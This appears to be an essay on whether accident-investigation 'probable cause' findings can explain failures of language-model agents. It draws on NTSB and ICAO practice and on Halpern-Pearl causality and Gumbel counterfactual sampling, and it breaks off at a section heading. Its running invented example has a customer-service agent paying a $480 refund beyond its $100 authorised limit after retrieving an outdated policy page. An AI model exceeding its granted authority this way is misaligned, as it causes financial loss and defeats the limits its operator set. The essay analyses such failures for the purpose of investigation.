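# Determining the Probable Cause of AI Failures

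## What a probable cause finding is and what an AI failure is made of

A probable cause finding is an accident investigation body's formal concluding statement of what most likely caused an accident. Its purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign liability. Investigators have written such findings about aircraft, trains, ships and pipelines for decades. When a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text) takes an action nobody authorised, the action results from several things at once: the numerical values set during training, a random draw, written instructions, the user's input, and the ordinary software around the model. Because it is possible that none of these malfunctioned, it is less clear whether an investigator could write a true and useful finding about an AI failure, and what they would need to know first.

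### The duty to find a probable cause

Section 1131 of title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to establish the facts, circumstances, and "cause or probable cause" of the accidents in its remit. That wording lets the Board report a conclusion without being certain of it, but does not specify how confident the Board must be.

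The Board's members decide the probable cause by vote, after staff investigate and write a draft. Homendy (2026), the Board's chairwoman, explained when opening a public Board meeting that members and staff use such meetings to discuss the draft together for the first time, including its findings, probable cause and recommendations. The main purpose of the process is to produce the recommendations. Writing to the agencies that would have to act on them, the NTSB (2026) describes its job as determining probable causes and issuing recommendations aimed at preventing future accidents.

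Congress also kept the finding out of damages suits. Section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code forbids litigants to use any part of a Board accident report in a civil action for damages over the accident. Federal regulations apply this bar to the report containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, and treat the investigators' factual report separately. A plaintiff therefore has to prove causation without relying on the Board's report, and the courts still decide questions such as whether a product was legally defective.

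The international rules make the same separation. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the UN civil aviation agency's standard for accident investigations, makes prevention their sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. ICAO protects investigation records because people who expect their words to be used in court become reluctant to talk to investigators. Findings also remain open to revision, because *Annex 13* requires a state to reopen a closed investigation if new and significant evidence appears.

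### Causes, contributing factors and the meaning of "probably"

ICAO lets states list "causes", "contributing factors" or both in a final report, though it defines the two differently. The list should include deeper systemic problems as well as the immediate events. Causes are actions, omissions, events or conditions that "led to" the accident, but ICAO doesn't define "led to". A contributing factor is something whose absence would have lowered the probability of the accident or made its consequences less severe. If $p_1$ is the probability of the accident with the factor present and $p_0$ the probability without it, the factor contributed to the accident when $p_1 > p_0$. ICAO sets no minimum gap between the two probabilities.

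The international federation of airline pilots, IFALPA, wants the word "cause" removed from accident reports. In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), it argues that journalists read only the paragraph under the "Causes" heading in a report of several hundred pages, and that the public then concludes that a few easily avoided errors explain the whole accident. It lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators never used the word or have dropped it. Pilots have an interest in this change because their actions are often the last before a crash, but Australia's experience partly supports their argument.

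The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) describes the bureau's own part in that history. In 1983 a tribunal criticised the bureau's predecessor for listing a single cause, a pilot's action, when other factors had also played a causal role. Investigators then switched to listing "significant factors", but mostly accepted only those with a near-certain link to the accident. Their findings were therefore shallow, covering pilot actions and technical faults but rarely organisational problems.

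The bureau defined a contributing safety factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been milder, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* now uses the shorter term "contributing factor". "Probably" means a likelihood above 66 per cent, a figure the bureau took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The definition is a softened version of the lawyer's but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it.

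The third limb matters most in practice. It lets investigators test each link in a chain separately, so a shift roster can count as contributing to a ship's grounding through the steps in between, even if nobody could show that the roster by itself probably grounded the ship. But the whole chain can be much less likely to hold than any single link. If three independent links are each 70 per cent likely to hold, the chain is only about 34 per cent likely to hold (0.7³). ATSB openly accepts this because testing links separately helps investigators find more things to fix. Its standard is stricter than a civil court's 50 per cent for factors close to the accident and may be looser for remote ones.

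A but-for test also counts too many things as contributing factors, so the bureau excludes those of a kind that does not increase risk. Suppose a train driver arrives ten minutes late, and the train leaves ten minutes late and then hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened without the delay, but the delay is not a contributing factor because that kind of lateness does not make railways more dangerous.

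At the inquest into an aircraft crash at Lockhart River in Queensland, the civil aviation regulator called the 66 per cent threshold too low. The coroner doubted such precision altogether, saying it might suit chemical or physical processes but perhaps not "the vagaries of human behaviour", and thought that more serious findings should require stronger proof. The doubt about precision is fair when the factor is a pilot's tiredness, because nobody can repeat the events, but it has less force against a machine that an investigator can restart from the same point a thousand times.

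### What one statement can hold: the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs the last minutes. A controller asked the jet's crew to switch to a different runway, whose approach path ran close to a helicopter route. The controller warned the helicopter crew about the jet, but because of poor radio reception, they did not hear that it was circling to the other runway. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight without having positively identified it. Twenty seconds before impact the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked those words. The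 helicopter was also flying above the route's maximum altitude.

The Board's statement begins "the probable cause of this accident was", in the singular, but lists about eight causes, depending on how one counts. The Board found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) placed the helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review the route regularly, and failed to act on recommendations about the collision risk. It also cited as causes the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots keeping apart by eye, the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, the overloaded tower team's loss of situation awareness, the lack of a process for assessing risk in real time, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter error. It listed five contributing factors as well, including the limits of the alerting equipment and the airport's unsustainable arrival rate. Michigan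 Public's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026) correctly reported that the Board did not attribute the accident to a single cause.

The Board's statement is long, but the Board still chose among possible causes, partly by ruling some out. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told a congressional committee that the crews' qualifications, fatigue, mechanical failure, and the weather had not contributed. The list also included tower staffing, which many people would have blamed because the tower was below its target level that night. However, enough staff were present to work the helicopter and airplane positions separately had the supervisor decided to do so.

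The line between "causal" and "contributing" is harder to defend because it seems to be a judgement by the Board, and the statement gives no formula that would let a reader reproduce it. The size of a factor's effect does not determine where it is listed. In the NTSB's own simulations, a newer alerting system, modified to work at lower altitudes, would have cut the risk of the collision by more than 90 per cent, yet the Board listed the equipment's limits as contributing. Fault does not determine it either, since several of the contributing items are failures by the FAA and the Army.

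Preventive action began before the Board had determined the probable cause. The Board issued two urgent recommendations about the route on 11 March 2025, and three days later the FAA removed the dangerous segment from its charts. The Board voted on the probable cause in January 2026 and, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Many of the recommendations apply far beyond Washington, including one that the FAA check every existing helicopter route in the country against new design criteria.

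### How a language model agent produces an act

Nearly every item in the Washington statement concerns something an investigator can inspect on its own, such as a charted route, a review that an order required, or an altimeter with a known tolerance. A language model has fewer things that can be inspected separately. It is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote.

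What training leaves behind is the weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. Given a text, the model uses them to compute a score $z_i$ for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator sets the temperature $T$. A low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high value spreads it out. The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each pick changes the input for all later picks, so one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer.

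Most of the other ingredients reach the model as text. The company that deploys the model writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that come before the user's input. Retrieval fetches documents or records and adds them to the input. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens. Training makes it likely to follow the system prompt over a conflicting user request, but no mechanism inside the model guarantees that it will.

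A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs it in a loop. When the model writes a request in the right format, the scaffolding executes it, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The transcript is the record of this process. It often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers or acts.

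In an invented case, a retailer runs a customer service agent on its website. The system prompt permits refunds of up to $100 within 30 days of delivery and requires the agent to pass all other requests to a human. A customer asks for a refund on a $480 coffee machine delivered 74 days ago and says that someone on the phone already promised it. Retrieval brings up an outdated returns page that nobody had deleted, which gives a 90-day window. The model writes a brief chain of thought that mentions the 90 days and the promise, then writes a request to the refund tool for $480. The retailer's engineers had built that tool to pay any amount up to the price of the order, with no check against the $100 limit. The tool pays the refund, and an accountant notices nine days later.

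The agent had no authority to approve that refund. An investigator could blame the model for overriding a clear limit, the retailer for leaving an old page in its files, the engineers for building a tool without a check, or the customer for claiming a promise that perhaps nobody made. All of these explanations look plausible from the transcript alone.

### Where the finding comes under strain

If the model requests the refund in 4 out of 100 runs with exactly this input, an investigator who reruns the conversation once will most likely see the agent behave correctly and learn almost nothing. (All the rates here are invented, as is the coffee machine.) The Australian test also becomes unreliable. Without the old returns page the refund would probably not have happened, but in a fresh run it would probably not have happened with the page either, so read literally the test admits any risk factor,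 relevant or not. ICAO's comparison of probabilities works better, because the page counts as contributing if removing it lowers the rate from 4 per cent to 1. The random draw itself looks rather like the late train driver, in that nothing would have gone wrong without it, but it would be odd to report it as the thing to fix.

In a conventional refund program, somebody wrote the rule that compares the amount with the limit, and an engineer can identify the line that is wrong or missing. The refund tool is conventional software, so its missing check is easy to identify. The model has no line of code that holds the $100 limit, and its tendency to exceed that limit when persuaded is spread over weights that also produce its good answers. Saying that the weights caused the failure would therefore be true but unhelpful.

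Causes acted jointly in accidents long before AI, and the Washington statement shows that a board can still reach a finding when they do. Accident models such as the Swiss cheese model and STAMP exist largely to organize such combinations. With a language model, the parts interact more tightly. Suppose the agent approves the refund in 0.1 per cent of runs with neither the old page nor the customer's claim of a promise, in 0.5 per cent with the page alone, in 1 per cent with the claim alone and in 4 per cent with both. The page then adds 3 percentage points when the claim is present and 0.4 when it is absent. No single number describes how much the page contributed, and an investigator who tests the parts one at a time could dismiss each as minor.

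Scale may be the hardest feature to fit into the traditional form. The same weights that served this customer are serving other retailers' customers at the same time, in millions of conversations. If 2 million of those in a month involve a refund and 1 in 100,000 ends in an unauthorised one, about 20 unauthorised refunds will go out that month, and the one the accountant noticed is among them. Aviation has a similar problem, so the Board's recommendations cover whole fleets and every route in the country. But an investigator of the coffee machine refund has to decide whether to explain that payment or the rate of such payments, which engineers would call the system's propensity to fail in this way. Deleting the old page protects one retailer and leaves the model unchanged for the others, while retraining changes the model for everyone, including the customers in the other 1,999,980 conversations,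 where nothing had gone wrong.

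## What it means for something to cause one sampled output

To explain one unauthorised refund, an investigator needs to know what it means for something to cause a single event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes claims of type causality, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims of actual causality, such as "the car's faulty brakes caused the accident". A probable cause finding is a claim of actual causality. Most experiments on AI systems measure how often a failure follows a change, which is evidence about type causality. To infer actual causality from that evidence, an investigator needs a definition of actual cause and, when the system samples its output, an assumption about randomness that no experiment can check.

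### Where the but-for test fails

To leave randomness out at first, suppose the refund agent always picks the most probable token, so that the same input always gives the same output. If the investigator deletes the outdated returns page from the input and the agent then refuses the refund, the page is a but-for cause of the refund. So is the missing check in the refund tool, because a check would have blocked the payment. The test often yields several causes at once, which is not a problem.

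The but-for test has trouble when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the agent had retrieved two outdated pages, both giving a 90-day window, and either one would have led it to approve the refund. Deleting only one page would not have changed the outcome, so by the but-for test neither page caused the refund, although deleting both would have prevented it. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down.

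The test also fails when one cause produces an effect before another cause can. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke it.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

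Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, repaired the test by first writing the case down as variables and equations. For the bottle, let $ST$ and $BT$ stand for Suzy and Billy throwing, $SH$ and $BH$ for their rocks hitting the bottle, and $BS$ for the bottle shattering:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

Billy's rock hits only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. The analyst sets $ST$ to 0 and solves the remaining equations to find what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown. The context $\vec{u}$ contains everything the model takes as given, such as the children's reasons for throwing.

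The 2015 version of the definition has three conditions for saying that $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ caused an outcome $\varphi$. Both must have happened. There must be some set of other variables $\vec{W}$ such that, if the analyst freezes them at the values $\vec{w}$ they actually had and changes $\vec{X}$ to some other value $\vec{x}'$, the outcome disappears:

$$\text{in context } \vec{u}: \quad \vec{X}=\vec{x}' \ \text{ and } \ \vec{W}=\vec{w} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{no } \varphi$$

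Finally, $\vec{X}$ must contain nothing unnecessary, so dropping a match and sneezing does not count as a cause of the fire. When $\vec{W}$ is empty, the definition reduces to the but-for test.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the analyst may hold $BH$ at 0. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle survives, which makes her throw a cause. Holding variables at their actual values never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause. Earlier versions of the definition also let the analyst give other variables values they never had, which produced some odd causes. If a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody poisoned, those versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival. They would also wrongly count a safety filter's scan of a harmless answer as a cause of the harmless outcome.

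Freezing doesn't help with the two outdated pages, because each page really was in the input. Under the definition, the pair of pages is the cause and each page is only part of a cause. It seems reasonable to report this in a finding, since the retailer has to delete both. Amounts can also matter. Halpern imagines one company dumping 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumping 60, after which the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 was enough, only the two together are. If it took 80, the larger polluter alone is the cause, though Halpern notes that the smaller one would usually also count as a contributing cause in law, and leaves open which answer is right.

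Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) prove in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that, roughly, a group's actions caused an outcome under this definition exactly when the group could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else acted according to the model. This makes the definition attractive for accident work, because a search for causes is also a search for people or components that could have stopped the accident.

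Whether something counts as a cause under the definition depends on the causal model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that something can be a cause in one model and not in a closely related one, and regards this as a virtue because it shifts the debate to which model better describes the case. If an investigator of the refund adds a variable for which page the agent relied on, and the agent relied on the first page, that page becomes a cause in its own right, much like Suzy's throw. But the investigator would need evidence of what the agent relied on, and the chain of thought may not be a reliable record. Halpern also concedes that no theorem shows that any version of the definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can show is that it is useful.

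### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, put a number on how close an outcome came to depending on a given cause. Let $k$ be the smallest number of changes to other variables after which the outcome would depend on this cause by the but-for test. The degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and 0 for anything that is not a cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter has degree 1/6. (Chockler and Halpern built the measure on the original 2001 definition, under which each of these voters is a full cause and not just part of one.)

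In the refund case, the model's request and the tool's missing check each have degree 1, because correcting either would have stopped the payment. The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility into shares for systems that involve chance, which is a separate exercise.

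The two outdated pages have degree 1/2 each. If the retailer had left ten such pages in its files, and any one of them was enough, each would have degree 1/10. The lower degree correctly reflects how little deleting one page would help, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the pages hardly mattered, even though the files are in a worse state with ten outdated pages than with two. The measure matches ordinary judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, describes an experiment in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The Chockler-Halpern measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did.

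Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the expected degree of responsibility given what the person knew or should have known. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. A probable cause finding does not assign blame, so an investigator can mostly leave it to the courts.

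### Picking "the" cause from many

Even a good definition identifies more causes than readers want. When people name just one, they seem to rely on what is normal. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses flowers that die in hot, dry weather while their owner is on holiday and the neighbour does not water them. They would have lived if the weather had been cooler or the neighbour had watered them. The equations treat the two factors alike, yet some philosophers call only the weather a cause, others include the neighbour, and others say it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

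Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to rank possible situations from more to less normal. Each candidate cause has at least one "witness", an imagined situation in which the analyst has changed that factor and the outcome does not occur. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what really happened, and the candidate with the most normal witness is the best cause. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, watering them would be very normal, so the failure to water them ranks high as a cause. "Normal" includes what usually happens, what morality or law requires, what a company's policy says, and how a machine is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if it broke a policy.

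Halpern and Hitchcock answer the objection that this makes causation subjective by arguing that the equations are objective once the analyst has chosen suitable variables. Only the last step, from the equations to "the" cause, depends on norms. They find this acceptable because, as Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe argued earlier, people name causes largely to identify what would be good to correct. This fits accident investigation well. It may also explain why no formula reproduces how the NTSB separated causal from contributing items in the Washington collision, if that separation partly reflects what the Board thought each organisation should have done.

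An AI system may often do something it should not do, so its behaviour can be normal in one sense and abnormal in another. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) objects that Halpern and Hitchcock put the different senses of "normal" into a single ranking, and proposes ordinary probabilities for what usually happens and separate norms for what should happen. If an agent exceeds its refund limit in 60 per cent of runs, doing so is usual for that agent but still breaches its instructions. An investigator with a single ranking has to decide which of these facts takes priority, and could end up excusing the agent because it fails so often.

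### From a higher rate to one failure

Real agents sample, so the definition must allow for chance. Halpern keeps the equations deterministic and puts all the chance into a variable outside the model, with a probability distribution over its values. He rejects putting probabilities into the equations themselves as too complicated. The analyst can then speak of the probability that A was a cause of B. This approach suits computer programs. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind rewrote simple game-playing agents and their surroundings as deterministic functions of a random seed. They could then rewind a run, change one thing at a chosen step and continue with the same seed, or change the seed to get an entirely new run.

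Suppose the retailer's system prompt contains a vague instruction to honour promises made by colleagues "within reason". The agent wrongly approves refunds like the one for the coffee machine in 8 per cent of runs with that instruction and 1 per cent without it. (These rates are invented and replace the earlier ones.) The instruction raises the failure rate, but it may not have caused this failure, because the agent sometimes approves such refunds without it.

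The quantity that an investigator wants is the probability of necessity, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both did occur:

$$PN = P(\text{no failure without the instruction} \mid \text{instruction present, failure occurred})$$

To see what the two rates reveal about it, imagine 10,000 possible settings of the random noise, all equally likely. With the instruction, 800 of them lead to a wrongful approval, and without it 100 do. At most 100 of the 800 failures would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 700 of them needed the instruction:

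$$PN \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{0.01}{0.08} = 0.875$$

The upper limit is 100 per cent, since it is possible that none of the 800 overlap with the 100.

This lower bound requires that nothing else differs systematically between runs with and without the instruction. An investigator can meet that condition by adding and removing the line while leaving everything else unchanged. Comparing the logs of different retailers may not meet it, because companies that write vague prompts may also keep untidy files. For the probability to be exactly 87.5 per cent, the instruction must also never prevent a wrongful approval that would otherwise have happened, an assumption called monotonicity. This is plausible but far from certain, because in some runs the word "promises" might lead the model to ask for proof and then refuse.

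The instruction was very probably necessary for this failure, but it was not sufficient, since most runs with the instruction do not fail. Under the same assumptions, if a run succeeded without the instruction, the probability that it would have failed with it is $(0.08-0.01)/(1-0.01)$, or about 7 per cent.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the test for "more probable than not", since the lower bound on the probability of necessity passes 50 per cent when the rate doubles. It passes ATSB's 66 per cent when the rate roughly triples. The vague instruction easily exceeds both thresholds, as does the outdated returns page from the earlier version of the example. That page raised the rate from 1 to 4 per cent, so its probability of necessity is at least 75 per cent.

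A factor can be the probable cause of a failure even if it lowers the average risk. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example with two equally large groups. A treatment raises the rate of a bad outcome from 10 to 40 per cent in one group and lowers it from 80 to 10 per cent in the other. The overall rate falls from 45 to 25 per cent, so the pooled figures give no positive lower bound on the share of bad outcomes among treated people that the treatment caused. But the first group's rise accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points, so at least 60 per cent of the bad outcomes among treated people would not have happened without treatment. Likewise, an instruction that makes an agent safer overall could be the probable cause of a particular failure, and an investigator who relied on the average would miss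 it.

### Holding the random draw fixed

The true answer lies in the range from 87.5 to 100 per cent. Where it falls depends on whether the analyst, when imagining the case without the instruction, keeps the same random draw or has the system draw again.

Keeping it the same requires a description of how the sampler turns noise into a token. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max construction. For every possible token $i$ with probability $p_i$, the sampler draws a random number $U_i$ from a fixed, lopsided bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the token with the highest total:

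$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + U_i)$$

This picks each token with exactly its probability $p_i$. It also separates the model's probabilities, $p_i$, from the random numbers, $U_i$, so an analyst can change $p_i$ and keep $U_i$ fixed.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". If "blue" is replaced with "purple" and the model continues with new noise, the second sentence might be quite different. With the original noise, the sentence keeps its form but becomes a remark about lavender. Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability that favours such similar answers. If a sampler chose token A when A and B had probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it would choose A again with the same noise at 0.7 and 0.3, because the odds have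 moved in A's favour.

In the refund case, we can treat the agent's decision as a single draw between "approve" and "refuse", where only the gap between the two options' noise values matters. With the instruction in the prompt, the agent approves the refund if the noise for "approve" exceeds the noise for "refuse" by more than 2.44, which happens 8 per cent of the time. Without the instruction, the gap has to exceed 4.60, which happens 1 per cent of the time. If the gap in the run under investigation was 3, the instruction was necessary for the failure, but if it was 5, the agent would have approved the refund anyway. The gap falls between the two thresholds in seven out of eight failures, so the probability that the instruction was necessary is 87.5 per cent.

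An investigator who had the noise could replace this probability with a yes or no, but most systems don't save it. Chatzi and colleagues propose storing the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory and lets the software recreate the noise later. Saving one seed for the whole run is not enough for their purpose, because the edited text may have a different length and the random numbers would then be applied to the wrong tokens.

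If nobody stored the noise, an investigator can partly infer it from the output. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this with hindsight Gumbel sampling. The output shows which token had the highest total at each step. The method draws a value for that total, then draws the other tokens' totals from distributions cut off at that value, so none can exceed it. Subtracting each token's $\log p_i$ from its total leaves noise values that would have produced the observed text. These values are plausible but not necessarily the real ones, so the investigator repeats the procedure many times. For the refund, it would produce noise gaps above 2.44 every time and above 4.60 in one case out of eight, which again gives 87.5 per cent.

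### Why no experiment settles the number

The answer changes if the system draws fresh noise in the imagined run without the instruction. That run has a 1 per cent chance of failing whatever happened in the real one, so the probability that the instruction was necessary is 99 per cent. A third, contrived sampler draws a number between 0 and 1. It approves with the instruction if the number is below 0.08, and without the instruction if the number is above 0.99. No draw leads to approval in both conditions, so the probability of necessity is 100 per cent.

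| Noise in the imagined run | Failures with the instruction, per 10,000 draws | Of these, failures without it too | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same, through Gumbel-max | 800 | 100 | 87.5% |
| Fresh | 800 | 8 | 99% |
| The same, through the contrived sampler | 800 | 0 | 100% |

All three arrangements produce failures in 8 per cent of runs with the instruction and 1 per cent without it. Rerunning the agent a million times in each condition would measure those two rates very precisely but would not help determine the last column. That column depends on how often the agent fails both with and without the instruction under the same noise, and each run shows the result in only one condition. More generally, Ravfogel and colleagues state that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention but differ on what would have happened in a past case. Zhang and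 colleagues likewise prove that every value between their bounds fits the data equally well. Information about the individual case can narrow the bounds, and in medicine it often does, because patients differ. But the investigator of the refund has already fixed the entire input, so only the noise still varies.

Software, unlike a patient, can run twice with the same noise. An investigator can do this if the operator stored the noise and the model's servers reproduce their own calculations, which they often don't. But the result depends partly on how someone happened to program the sampler. Another company could run the same weights with a different sampler, produce outputs with identical statistics, and get a different answer about the same refund. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max by citing its simplicity and its long use in research on human choice, not any measurement. No measurement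 could show whether "would have happened anyway" should mean with the same noise or with new noise.

There is nevertheless good reason to distrust the 99 per cent figure, which comes entirely from the rarity of failures without the instruction. If the instruction had no effect and the agent failed in 1 per cent of runs either way, assuming fresh noise would still give a 99 per cent probability that the instruction was "necessary", whereas Gumbel-max would give zero. ATSB's test, read literally, has the same defect. The lower bound avoids it without requiring the investigator to choose a sampler, so it is probably the safest number to report. The choice of figure hardly matters for strong factors, since 87.5 and 99 per cent both exceed any threshold in use. It matters a great deal for an instruction that raises the failure rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent, because the lower bound is then 33 per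 cent while the fresh-noise figure is still 99 per cent.

### When the output is an action

The single draw between "approve" and "refuse" was a simplification. A real agent writes perhaps hundreds of tokens before it calls the refund tool, and the construction attaches noise to positions in the text. Removing the vague instruction may change how the chain of thought begins. The noise that favoured "approve" at the fortieth token may then favour the same word in the middle of a sentence about which requests a human has to approve. In that case monotonicity is no longer guaranteed, and the fixed-noise answer could be anywhere from 87.5 to 100 per cent.

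*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that token-level counterfactuals are often unsuitable for agents. In its example, an agent in an adventure game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual asks what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. The token-level method raises the probability of the token the agent actually produced, so it makes the agent more likely to choose "2" and recklessly face the lion, even though its original choice was cautious.

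Pona and colleagues instead add a variable for what the action means, such as cautious or courageous. They infer the noise behind that variable from the observed choice, work out which meaning the agent would have expressed in the new scene, and then pick among the actions with that meaning. In the lion example, this favours the two cautious options. The method needs only samples from the model, not access to its internals. In tests on a text-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved the meaning of the original action better than the token-level method.

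For the refund, the variable might be whether the agent treats an unverified promise as permission. That is closer to what an investigator wants to know than what happens to the fortieth token. But a person or another language model has to choose the variable, and a different choice can change the answer. If the investigator sorts actions only into "polite" and "impolite", the method will preserve the agent's politeness, and the investigator will learn little about the refund.

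### "The random draw caused it"

A retailer's lawyer might argue that the vague instruction is irrelevant, because the agent behaves correctly in 92 per cent of runs with it in the prompt. On this argument, the agent approved the refund because of an unlucky draw, and would have refused with most other draws. By the but-for test, the draw was a cause of the approval.

The Halpern-Pearl definition allows only variables inside the model to be causes, so whether it excludes the random draw depends on where the analyst chose to put the noise. Statistical normality doesn't exclude the draw either. Draws that lead to a refusal are much more common than draws that lead to an approval, so a different draw would have been more normal, which makes the unlucky draw a strong candidate for "the" cause. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* proposes keeping frequencies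 apart from norms, which helps here because the draw was unusual but broke no rule, and the random number generator worked as it should.

The better reply uses the purpose of naming a cause, which Hitchcock and Knobe take to be finding something to correct. Nobody can correct a draw, because it is over, the next one is independent of it, and nobody could follow a rule against unlucky draws. The instruction will stay in the prompt and affect later outputs unless someone removes it, and removing it lowers the rate from 8 per cent to 1 per cent.

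The lawyer does have a point about how the system uses randomness, because somebody chose that design and can change it. If the decision were a single draw, halving the temperature would cut wrongful approvals from 8 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, although it would make them more frequent in cases where "approve" is the more probable token. The scaffolding could also run the agent three times independently and pay only if at least two runs approve, which would bring the rate down to about 1.8 per cent. An investigator can test these settings in the same way as the instruction, and a finding could reasonably list as a contributing factor that the retailer let the agent pay out $480 on one sampled answer.

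## How accident models assign causes

Halpern's definition identifies the causes within a causal model, but an investigator first has to decide what the model should contain, for instance whether last year's maintenance budget belongs in it. Accident models guide that choice because each is a theory of what an accident is. Depending on the model, an accident is the end of a chain of events, the joint result of several factors, a path through gaps in layers of defence, or a loss of control over a hazardous process.

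### The chain of events and where to stop

In *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931, H. W. Heinrich compared an injury to the last in a row of five dominoes. The dominoes were, in order, the worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. When the first fell, it brought down the rest, but a safety engineer could prevent the injury by removing the middle one. Heinrich did not fully believe the metaphor. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins points out in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023) that Heinrich conceded two pages later that people with faults may never act unsafely and that a person may fall without being hurt.

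Investigators still reason in chains of events, though usually better ones. Nancy Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives the example of a tank that explodes under pressure after water gets in and corrodes the metal. An investigator works backwards from the explosion and labels one of these events the root cause, usually defined as an event whose removal would have prevented the outcome. But the water, the corrosion and the pressure all fit that definition. So might a hatch left open and a manager's decision to cancel the inspection that would have found it.

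The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying causes after an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule" for ending the analysis. He thought investigators often stop at the operator because it is difficult to continue tracing causes "through" a human, an explanation Leveson repeats. A metallurgist can find out why a plate corroded by examining it, but investigators have to ask an operator why they opened a valve, and the operator may be dead or unwilling to answer for legal reasons.

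Hopkins suggests a better rule, which is that an investigator should keep only the causes somebody can control. Any injury has infinitely many but-for causes, including the fact that the worker came in that day. The rule fits Hitchcock and Knobe's view that people name causes to find what to correct. However, it makes the stopping point depend on the reader, since a plant manager controls training and a regulator controls inspections. The rule also sets no outer limit, because somebody controls almost every budget and policy. James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, worried in 1997 that investigators had perhaps gone too far in pursuing contributing factors far from the accident in time and place.

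People nevertheless press investigators for one cause. *Cause is Something You Construct*, a chapter by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, lists some reasons: not knowing why a system failed is frightening, people want to start on countermeasures or change their own behaviour, and some want punishment. Wanting to start on countermeasures is a good reason to want an answer quickly, but it isn't evidence that the accident had only one cause.

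### What a list of factors leaves out

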